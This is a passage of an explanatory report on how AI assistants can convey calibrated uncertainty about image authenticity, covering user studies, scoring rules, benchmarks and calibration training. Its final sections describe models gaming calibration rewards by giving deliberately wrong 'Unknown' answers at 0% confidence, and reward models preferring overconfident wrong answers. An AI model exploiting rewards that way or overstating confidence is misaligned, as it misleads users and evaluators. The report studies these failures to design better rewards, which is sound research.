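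On the factual claims, however, the AI was always right, and its answers raised people's accuracy from 63.3% to 80.0%. Anything that made people follow those answers less was therefore bound to look harmful. If an assistant hedges when it is more likely to be wrong, people should change their judgments less after a hedged answer. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did include wrong answers, in which starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's over-reliance on the wrong ones.

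The hedged answers in Wu's experiment favoured one side ("it might be Rio de Janeiro"), and most people either moved towards that side or stayed where they were. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's "it is possible, but I don't have any information" favoured neither side, so people had to guess which way it leaned. So an assistant that is unsure about the Varnley photograph should at least tell the daughter which explanation it considers more likely, if it has grounds to prefer one.

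### Doubt about one part of an answer

An answer about a photograph usually contains several claims, so a single percentage for the whole answer hides differences in the assistant's confidence. The assistant may be certain that the photograph shows Mill Street and fairly sure that it was taken in 2019, but not know whether the town is flooding today.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in finer detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it in one of three forms: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

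| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change |

None of the three made people significantly more or less accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less sure of their own answers, yet they also checked less, clicking fewer links and searching the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt they could judge the answer's reliability from the scores alone. That would be sensible if the scores were good, but the researchers did not select them for quality, because they wanted to reproduce what current models do, and models often give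 high confidence scores to wrong answers. People who rely on such scores instead of checking are therefore using a worse source of information.

The three forms also looked different. The single score was a bar, the steps were a diagram of linked boxes, and the words had coloured backgrounds, so some of the effects may come from the graphics rather than the level of detail.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 participants judge eight factual claims. For each claim, participants saw an AI verdict of true or false, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open with a click. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the system was uncertain.

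People used the verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The stated certainty couldn't help them tell which verdicts were right, because the researchers had made the verdict right equally often at high and low certainty. People could still tell good advice from bad, using 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Explaining the reasons for the uncertainty made no difference to how often they used the verdict.

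The documents seem the most likely reason for their success. People reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the stated certainty in only 31.0%. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, while people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Every group had access to the documents, though, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them.

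Some of the percentages were also hard to interpret. One verdict read "False", with 31% certainty. If a claim must be either true or false, 31% certainty that it is false implies that it is probably true. But the figure came from a measure of how evenly the model was split between the two words, which participants couldn't have been expected to know. The most sensible response was to treat a low number as a general warning and ignore its literal meaning.

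The two experiments suggest that seeing the 2019 newspaper picture beside the answer would help the daughter more than getting only a percentage or a link. She could compare the puddles herself in a few seconds.

### A detector's probability and its error rate

The best-known experiment with probabilities used videos and a detector that is now old. For *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) built a website where 9,492 people judged short clips of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes. People set a slider between certainty that the clip was genuine and certainty that it was a deepfake. The site then showed them the probability of a deepfake according to the program that had won a large deepfake detection contest, and let them move the slider again.

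The 304 recruited participants were right about 66% of the clips before they saw the program's probability. Accuracy was 73% after people saw it, according to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a later study of how well people spot deepfakes. The program alone scored 80% on the sample that people saw, so the average person with its help did worse than the program would have done without them. *Diverse Misinformation* makes the combination look better than either alone because it compares the 73% with the program's score of 65% on the contest's full set of 4,000 videos. Groh and colleagues also conclude that people and the program together beat either alone, but they are presumably referring to the pooled answers of many people, which they examined separately.

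People may have been less accurate than the program because they so often ignored it. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) reports that they adjusted their answer only 24% of the time and changed their minds 12% of the time. Yet when the program was wrong, it often lowered people's accuracy. It gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake and one of Vladimir Putin 8%. Probabilities that low are no more cautious than simply answering "real", and may be more persuasive because they look like measurements.

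Josephs and colleagues used the same slider design but replaced the probability with a yes-or-no verdict, "The model estimates that this video is REAL" or "FAKE". A second group saw the video again after a program had exaggerated its flaws, so that a fake face rippled and warped. People followed the program's advice more often when they saw the distortion, and were more accurate and more confident. The program's verdicts were always correct in this experiment, so it is unknown whether people would resist a convincing distortion of a genuine face. Still, like the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the result suggests that people make better use of something they can inspect.

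The yes-or-no verdicts in this experiment are hard to compare with the probabilities in the previous one because the videos, the participants and the accuracy of the advice all differed.

Another option is to give a yes-or-no verdict and state how often the system makes mistakes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*. Their 390 participants judged 32 faces with the help of one supposed detector and 32 with another. The researchers told them that one detector called 3% of real faces synthetic and the other 30%. Half of the participants had first read about kidnapping scams and bullying with deepfakes. The table shows how often people followed each verdict.

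| Stated false alarm rate | "Synthetic", no stories | "Real", no stories | "Synthetic", after stories | "Real", after stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59% | 67% | 57% | 70% |
| 30% | 53% | 74% | 63% | 72% |

People who hadn't read the stories rightly trusted a "synthetic" verdict less when they knew that the detector raised many false alarms. But they also trusted its "real" verdicts more. Zhou and colleagues suspect that participants assumed a detector with many false alarms would rarely miss a fake. That is often true in practice, but nobody had told them the miss rate. If both detectors missed the same share of fakes, a "real" verdict from the one with more false alarms would be weaker evidence, because it calls only 70% of real faces real, compared with 97% for the other.

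The people who had read the stories followed the error-prone detector's "synthetic" verdicts more often than the better detector's. Fear of deepfakes does not easily explain this, because the stories did not make people rate the risk any higher when the researchers asked at the end.

In both groups, people accepted a verdict of "real" more readily than one of "synthetic". Neither verdict was informative, because the researchers had arranged for each to be wrong half the time. The experiment therefore measured how people responded to a stated error rate, not whether it helped them. Its clearest lesson is that people need the miss rate and the base rate, as well as the false alarm rate, to judge how far to trust a verdict.

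### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared flat, categorical and probabilistic verdicts on the authenticity of the same images. In the closest experiments, Groh and colleagues gave everyone a probability, Zhou and colleagues gave everyone a flat verdict, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested a single label, which did not change how confident people were in their answers.

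An experiment that settled the matter would keep the assistant's judgement the same for everyone and change only the form of the answer:

1. Collect at least a hundred pictures with captions, covering authentic, edited, synthetic and miscontextualised items. Some of the synthetic and edited ones should accompany true claims, so that a verdict on the picture isn't automatically a verdict on the event.
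2. Have one assistant judge every picture once and record its probability for each category. Keep its mistakes.
3. Ask each participant how likely it is that a camera recorded the scene, that nobody changed it in a way that matters, and that the event in the caption happened.
4. Show the assistant's judgement in a form chosen at random: a flat "real" or "fake", the most likely category, a probability for each category, or the category and its probability together. A further group sees nothing.
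5. Repeat the questions, and let people open the evidence or search before they answer.

The interface could be based on the web experiment by Tan and colleagues, which also asked people to pick up to three reasons for each judgement from a fixed list. The new version would need captions and a zoom function, which the researchers had disabled. They also warned participants that some of the pictures might be AI-generated. Such warnings matter because *Diverse Misinformation* found that people who weren't looking for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time. The warning is realistic here because someone who asks "is this real?" is already suspicious.

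Two choices could decide the outcome in advance. The first is which flat verdict to give a genuine photograph with the wrong date. Either verdict is defensible, so each should have its own group. The second is whether to show the model's own probabilities or corrected ones. If the assistant reports 95% for nearly every picture, as the models in Tan's test did, its probabilities will work much like flat verdicts. One group should therefore see the model's own probabilities, and another should see probabilities that the researchers have corrected using pictures of known origin.

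To benefit from graded verdicts, people also need a way to check the doubtful ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant is right about 95% of the easy pictures and 65% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. People who follow every yes-or-no verdict will be right 80% of the time. Well-calibrated probabilities would show them which verdicts are weak, but if they then judge the hard pictures by eye and are right about 65% of those, their overall accuracy will still be 80%. If they look for an earlier copy instead, and that makes them right about 85% of the hard pictures, their overall accuracy will rise to 90%. An experiment in which people can only look at the picture and answer could therefore find no benefit from graded verdicts, even if they are very useful to people who can search for the original or ask someone who would know.

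## How should graded verdicts be scored?

Most tests of AI systems count only correct answers, so they do not reward a system for stating its uncertainty honestly. Suppose the evidence gives a photograph a 55% chance of being genuine. An assistant that answers "real" with complete certainty and one that answers "real, 55%" will both be right 55% of the time. An assistant that answers "unsure" does worse than both if the test counts that answer as a failure, as NewsGuard's test did.

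A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

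The outcome is 1 if the photograph is genuine and 0 if it isn't. Stating 100% costs nothing when the photograph is genuine and 1 when it isn't, so the expected penalty is 0.45. Stating 55% has an expected penalty of 0.55 × 0.45² + 0.45 × 0.55², or about 0.25. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the assistant states *x*, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the photograph is. The second part is zero only when the assistant states exactly *p*.

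Another rule, which gives the assistant as many points as the probability it put on the right answer, rewards exaggeration. If an assistant is rightly 55% confident, it earns 0.505 points on average by reporting 55% and 0.55 by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against a rule of this kind despite its intuitive appeal.

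The Brier score also rewards an assistant for telling strong cases from weak ones, which expected calibration error does not. The invented assistant was right about 45 of the 60 photographs it judged with 95% confidence and 24 of the 40 it judged with 70%, which gives an average penalty of 0.237. The penalty would have been 0.214 if it had stated 69% every time, and 0.209 if it had stated 75% for the first group and 60% for the second. Both alternatives have a calibration error of zero, but the second has a lower penalty because it separates the stronger cases from the weaker ones.

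### Scoring four categories

With several categories, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them. The log score uses only the probability given to the true category:

Brier penalty = sum over all categories of (stated probability − outcome)²

log penalty = −ln(probability stated for the true category)

Here is how both would score the verdict on the Varnley photograph, which was 80% miscontextualised, 15% authentic, 3% synthetic and 2% edited.

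| What the photograph turns out to be | Brier penalty | Log penalty | Brier penalty for a flat "miscontextualised" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscontextualised | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Authentic | 1.36 | 1.90 | 2 |
| Synthetic | 1.60 | 3.51 | 2 |
| Edited | 1.62 | 3.91 | 2 |

If the four probabilities are right, the graded verdict has an expected Brier penalty of 0.34 and the flat one 0.40. Under the log score, the flat verdict's expected penalty is infinite, because it gives no chance at all to something that could happen. (With only two categories, this version of the Brier score gives twice the penalty of the simpler formula, so figures from the two versions shouldn't be compared.)

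The Brier and log scores can disagree about which of two imperfect assistants is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that more data won't resolve the disagreement. Suppose two assistants each judge 97 photographs in 100 correctly, but one always states 99.9% confidence and the other always states 90%. The first has the better Brier score (0.030 against 0.034), while the second has the better log score (0.17 against 0.21). *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. When an assistant's "99.9%" might get an honest customer accused of fraud, the log score seems the better choice, perhaps with a cap on the penalty for any single answer so that one disastrous mistake can't decide the whole test.

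### When some mistakes are worse than others

Neither score depends on how close a wrong category is to the right one, which matters for grades with a natural order, such as PolitiFact's. If a claim is *False*, a verdict split evenly between *False* and *Half True* is better than one split evenly between *False* and *True*, but both have a Brier penalty of 0.5.

The ranked probability score, whose formula appears in *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), deals with this by adding up the stated probabilities from the bottom of the scale, doing the same for the outcome, and summing the squared differences between the two running totals. On a three-step scale, the first verdict scores 0.25 and the second 0.5. Weighted kappa is similar for systems that name a grade without a probability, because it counts a three-step disagreement as worse than a one-step disagreement.

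These measures don't suit the four authenticity categories, because the score depends on the order in which the categories are listed. Suppose the Varnley photograph is from 2019. If the order is authentic, edited, synthetic, miscontextualised, the verdict's ranked score is 0.091. Moving "miscontextualised" to second place lowers the score to 0.026. Someone could reasonably rank pictures by how much of the content a camera recorded, but a false date can't be ranked that way.

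A *cost matrix* is more flexible. It states how much harm each wrong answer does for each true category, and no order is needed. A simple one comes from a competition for detectors of fake speech, described by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*. Rejecting a genuine recording costs 1, accepting a fake costs 10, and the organisers assume that 5% of recordings are fake. The expected cost per recording is then 0.95 × the false alarm rate plus 0.5 × the miss rate, which they rescale to

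cost = 1.9 × false alarm rate + miss rate

A detector that accepts everything scores 1, so any score above 1 is worse than having no detector. The organisers calculate the score twice, first at the threshold that turns out best for each detector and then at the threshold implied by the stated penalties for errors and the base rate. *QBFF* (2026) explains that the difference between the two scores is the amount that poor calibration adds.

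How much harm a mistake does depends on the decision a particular person faces, though, and scoring an assistant by that harm can reward a misleading answer. Suppose that telling the daughter "this is from 2019" about a photograph from this morning has a loss of 10, because she won't ring her mother, and that every other mistake has a loss of 1. Given the 80% verdict, "this is from 2019" has an expected loss of 1.55 and "this is from this morning" only 0.85, so the scoring favours the second answer even though it is probably false. It would be better for the assistant to report the probabilities and add that she should ring anyway.

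Accuracy, the Brier score and the log score also rest on assumptions about how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine item do equal harm, the right threshold for calling an item fake is 50%. If the harms differ, so does the threshold. Accuracy tests only the 50% threshold, so it can't distinguish two probabilities on the same side of it, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold, while the log score gives extra weight to those near 0% and 100%. Equal weighting makes the Brier score a reasonable default for an assistant whose users have many different purposes.

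### Giving credit for "unsure"

One way to reward sensible abstention is to give 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "unsure", and minus *c* points for a wrong one. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). With a deduction of 3 points, an assistant should answer when it is more than 75% sure, so it should say "unsure" about the 55% photograph. Testers have to state the deduction beforehand, since the assistant can't otherwise work out when to abstain.

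If there is no agreed deduction, a test can report accuracy at a fixed rate of abstention. The invented assistant above judges 69% of its photographs correctly. If it withholds its 40 least confident verdicts, it judges 75% of the rest correctly. An assistant whose confidence was random would stay at 69%. Comparing systems at the same rate of abstention prevents one from looking better because it answered fewer hard questions. The test should also list abstentions by category, because an assistant that declines to judge most genuine photographs would be little use to honest customers.

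If a test doesn't record refusals separately, they can end up as verdicts. In *MERIT*, Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rebuild a rival system for detecting misinformation in pictures with captions. The rebuilt system refused to analyse the picture in 93.1% of cases, yet still produced a verdict on the post. The refusals helped it accept more of the authentic posts than MERIT did, but it also missed more misinformation, and readers can't tell why from the table of results.

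The same experiment shows that a popular measure, F1, can give a high score to a system that calls nearly everything false. About 70% of the test posts were misinformation. A stripped-down version of MERIT flagged all of them, along with 97.3% of the authentic posts, and got the best F1 score of any version, 82.7% against 81.7% for the full system. Its balanced accuracy was 51.3%, about the same as random guessing. Shopnil and colleagues report both figures and point out the problem.

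### What a forced choice hides

*WildAIGC-Bench*, published in October 2026, is among the best current tests of pictures that really circulated, and it requires a yes-or-no answer. Yu and colleagues used AI models to search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for candidate images, and human reviewers then checked the evidence for each. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested ten visual detectors, six multimodal models specialised in forensics and eight general-purpose models. The last column applies the *ASVspoof 5* costs to a selection of their results.

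| System | Fakes caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Cost (1 = accepting everything) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% | 0.43 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% | 0.49 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.5% | 16.6% | 72.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% | 0.63 |
| B-Free (visual detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% | 0.70 |
| FakeVLM (forensic specialist) | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% | 1.28 |

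MiniMax-M3 has higher balanced accuracy than GPT-5.6 Sol but scores worse on error cost, because false alarms add up when only 5% of items are fake. FakeVLM catches the most fakes of the six detectors, yet it is worse than using no detector. On 37% of the AI-generated images, at least 18 of the 24 systems answered "real".

The general-purpose models had to answer "real" or "fake" even if the evidence was inconclusive, and to mention any uncertainty in a short written reason. The accuracy figures are based only on the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 357 fakes as real, and its score would be the same whether it was certain about all of them or had called every one a close guess, even though a confident mistake is much worse for a user.

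The forced choice makes chatbots and detectors directly comparable and stops a model from avoiding hard pictures. Asking for a probability would have achieved both, since researchers can convert a 55% chance that a picture is real into "real" afterwards. It would also have recorded the model's confidence, which can't be recovered from the word "real" alone. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses two-way judgements for authenticity, with labels that depend only on whether an image came from a camera or a generator.

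It is less clear how much a graded answer would have revealed. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edits, and compared the scores that the ten visual detectors gave to each pair. On average, the detectors classified both pictures correctly in only 2.5 of the 20 pairs, but scored the edit as more suspicious in 11.4, compared with 10 expected from guessing. Three detectors each reached 14, but a detector that guessed would do at least that well about 6% of the time. For small edits, then, most of these detectors' scores seem to have contained little information that a yes-or-no verdict would lose.

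### Labels for missing and conflicting evidence

Tests of written claims have accepted less definite answers for longer. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) labels 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. The dataset excludes claims that depended on pictures. A verdict earns credit only if the system also finds suitable evidence, much as in EviLens.

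Even when given the evidence that human annotators had found, their own system had an F1 score of only 0.15 on the fourth label, "conflicting", compared with 0.74 on "refuted". It applied the "conflicting" label whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support a claim and another to refute it, but often the second piece only added background. Later systems have better overall scores. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists verdict accuracies of up to 75.2% on the development set. Always answering "refuted" would score 61% on that set, more than the 53.2% that GPT-4o scored without any evidence.

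The successor for claims with images had the same problem. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, describe a competition with 352 test claims, of which 78% were refuted, 6% lacked evidence and 2% had conflicting evidence. The winning team scored 0.55 overall but zero on the claims that lacked evidence. The organisers' simple baseline scored 0.19 on those claims, higher than any competitor. A team that never uses the two less definite labels loses at most 8% of the claims, so teams had little to gain from working on them. Averaging the score over the four labels would change that, but with only about seven conflicting claims, one lucky answer would move the total by several points.

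"Not enough evidence" also describes the state of the investigation, while the authenticity categories describe the item itself. The Varnley photograph is authentic, edited, synthetic or miscontextualised regardless of how much anyone knows about it. If an assistant assigned 40% to "not enough evidence" and divided the other 60% among the four categories, the 40% would have no clear meaning. A test could instead score the probabilities for the four categories and have the assistant judge separately whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

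### Problems with the test items

Scores depend on reliable labels, which researchers usually get by removing difficult cases. Yu and colleagues left out images if AI involvement was uncertain. Schlichtkrull and colleagues sent a claim back for a second round when two annotators disagreed, and discarded it if they still disagreed. Both decisions are reasonable for a test of accuracy, but they would also exclude the five politicians' pictures that Google's detector flagged and their owners defended. Users most need an accurate estimate of uncertainty, such as "60%", in cases like these.

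A proper scoring rule can handle disputed labels. If three of five reviewers call a picture edited and two call it authentic, a test can score the assistant against each reviewer and take the average. The answer with the best average score is then 60% edited and 40% authentic. This rewards predicting the reviewers, who could be wrong, so a test should separate these items from those with an original photograph or other firm proof.

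An edited photograph with a false date fits two of the four categories, but the four probabilities have to add up to 100%. The simplest solution is to ask separate questions (did a camera record the scene, did anyone edit the image, and is the caption right?) and add up their Brier scores. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is still proper. Rothermel and colleagues already separate authenticity from context in a similar way.

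The base rate of fakes in a test rarely matches the rate in use. Nearly half of the images in *WildAIGC-Bench* are fake, but only because Yu and colleagues collected that many, and an assistant that sensibly assumed a rate of 1% would look far too trusting. *ASVspoof 5* avoids this problem with a cost formula that uses the two error rates and an assumed base rate of 5%, so the share of fakes in its main test, about 80%, doesn't affect the result. *ASVspoof 5* also includes a version of the log score for likelihood ratios, which gives 1 to a detector that always reports a ratio of 1 and a lower score to a useful one. Testers can adjust a Brier score by giving each genuine photograph more weight, provided the instructions state which base rate the assistant should assume.

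Old tests can also overstate how well detectors handle new fakes. Yu and colleagues trained a detector, PE-518, that averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks and 60.6% on theirs. One of the eight, *WildRF*, had also supplied training images. Scores fell for all ten visual detectors, by between 5 and 36 points. Yu and colleagues plan to keep adding images as new cases appear, but this helps only if results are also reported by date, because a combined score can hide poor performance on the newest generators.

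Models may also recognise a famous picture instead of judging it. Lead Stories alone supplied 131 of the 600 AI images in *WildAIGC-Bench*, and a model could have read its articles in training. Some use of background knowledge is legitimate. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the 2025 wildfires, as a good fact-checker would have done. But remembering a published verdict doesn't help a model judge a new picture. Cao and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing claims from before and after January 2025, when the training data of the winning team's model ended. The team scored higher on the later claims, 0.73 against 0.53, the opposite of what memory would produce, but there were only 22 later claims.

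Text around a picture can also reveal whether it is fake. In 126 cases, Yu and colleagues tested both a whole social media post and the picture cropped from it. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61.9% of the fakes in the whole posts but 34.1% in the cropped pictures, sometimes missing a fake because cropping had removed a visible watermark. Users may upload either version, so a test should report results for both.

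### Should readers be the final test?

An assistant can have an excellent Brier score and still fail to inform people, if they misread "weak evidence of editing" as evidence against editing. This is a good reason to measure what people believe after reading an answer. Discernment is the usual measure, but like accuracy it only counts yes or no, so it gives no credit for making someone less sure that a doubtful photograph is authentic.

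Scoring verdicts by readers' discernment could even favour overconfident answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people moved less towards hedged answers than towards neutral ones. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and its readers would otherwise guess, any wording, even a false claim of certainty, will raise their discernment if it gets them to follow the assistant more often.

Applying the Brier score to the readers' estimates solves this. Each reader estimates how likely it is that the photograph shows this morning's flood, both before and after reading the assistant's answer. A reader who starts at 50% has a penalty of 0.25. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, a reader who ends up 80% confident in its verdict has an expected penalty of 0.16, and one who ends up certain has an expected penalty of 0.20. The assistant therefore scores better when its wording conveys its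 actual reliability than when it makes readers certain, and it gains nothing when readers ignore its answer.

For an assistant meant to inform people, the best final test is to score the probabilities readers give after seeing its verdicts, but this can't replace other tests. It is slow, it needs new participants for every change of wording, and a bad result doesn't show whether the assistant's probabilities were wrong or readers misunderstood them. Scoring the assistant's own probabilities on the same photographs would help distinguish these causes. If the assistant's penalty is 0.16 and its readers' is 0.24, improving the wording is more urgent than improving the model.

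## How can a model be trained to give graded verdicts?

Researchers can also train a model with a score that rewards honest probabilities. Training with one such score, the Brier score, has greatly reduced overconfidence in small models. Nearly all the evidence comes from written questions and mathematics problems, so it is unclear how well the method would work for photographs.

### Why ordinary training produces flat answers

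During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Pretraining uses a log score, so it favours honest probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after the reinforcement learning that followed.

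In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries out answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "unsure", so a guess is worth more than an honest "unsure". Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is never the best answer under such scoring, whatever the model believes.

Public tests add to the pressure to guess, because developers want high scores on them. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers and to state in every question how confident a model should be before answering. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy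 incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) makes the same case against accuracy-based tests.

Training on human preferences also discourages models from expressing doubt. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a *reward model* to predict those choices and use its scores in further training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices were similar, with people slightly preferring plain text to emphatic text and disliking hedging. "This photograph is from 2019" would therefore tend to score higher than "This photograph is probably from 2019", even when the second describes the evidence better.

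Reward models have a similar bias when confidence is stated as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models preferred the version with the higher score whether the answer was good or bad. All the reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) still preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer that expressed doubt. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the one that sounded uncertain. A correction to the reward models significantly reduced the bias.

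### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

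p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest by stating the true probability. Its average score is then *p*², which is larger for likelier answers, so the model also does best by choosing the likeliest one. For the Varnley photograph, "from 2019" scores 0.64 on average with a stated confidence of 80% and 0.60 with 100%. "From this morning" averages only about 0.02, even with the correct confidence of 15%.

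Damani and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets |
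|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with half a point for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Reward for right answers, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Giving half a point for "I don't know" helped much less, because it only teaches a model to judge whether its confidence is above 50%, not how far above or below. An assistant trained with the half-point reward might learn to say "unsure" about a photograph without learning to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%.

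Asking for more careful reasoning did not work as well as the reward. When the researchers told the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward failed to change the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B. After 437 training steps, the model's confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates prepared examples, reduced the calibration error to 0.031. The failed runs had received little tuning, so they show only that the reward method doesn't work automatically. It may have failed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already tries, and this model rarely tried a low number.

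*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.039 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.133 for Llama-3-8B after training with a Brier reward. Each model used only seven or eight different confidence values, but that would be enough for most verdicts on photographs. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the model's confidence in its reasoning.

### When hedging pays too well

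Training needs to reward both accuracy and calibration. If it rewards only calibration, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to zero.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards allow this trick. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model should give up on every question it would probably get wrong. With a log penalty, it should give up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. The table shows how accurate a small Qwen model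 was after training with each reward, again on questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With a Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With a double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With a log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the last two rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage was hard to predict, since the double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

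A milder form of blanket hedging appears when models learn to mark doubtful answers in words. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a right answer earned 5 points without an "uncertain" marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. Under this scheme, using the marker raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. The training also penalized overuse of the marker, but Llama-3.1-8B still marked 41% of its right answers, as well as 73% of its wrong ones.

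The safe rewards can also favour one kind of error. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed some that penalise slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. In most of their experiments, the trained models erred in the expected direction. A company whose assistant checks refund photographs might choose a reward that penalises slight overconfidence more, so that the assistant is less likely to tell a merchant that an honest customer's picture is certainly fake.

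The trick depends on the model choosing the answer that its confidence refers to. For authenticity, a simpler way to prevent it is to always ask the same question: "What is the probability that a camera recorded this scene?" The model then has no deliberately wrong answer to choose, and it can only lose by stating a false probability.

Training a model to answer fixed questions may not require reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) considers a method that picks one option at random according to the model's probabilities. The reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it isn't, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, this changes the model in the same direction as training directly on the Brier score. Direct training is therefore enough when the correct option is known, and reinforcement learning is needed when only the result of the chosen action is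 visible. An assistant that has to decide what to search for may still need reinforcement learning, because there is often no single correct search to imitate.

### Probabilities for several categories

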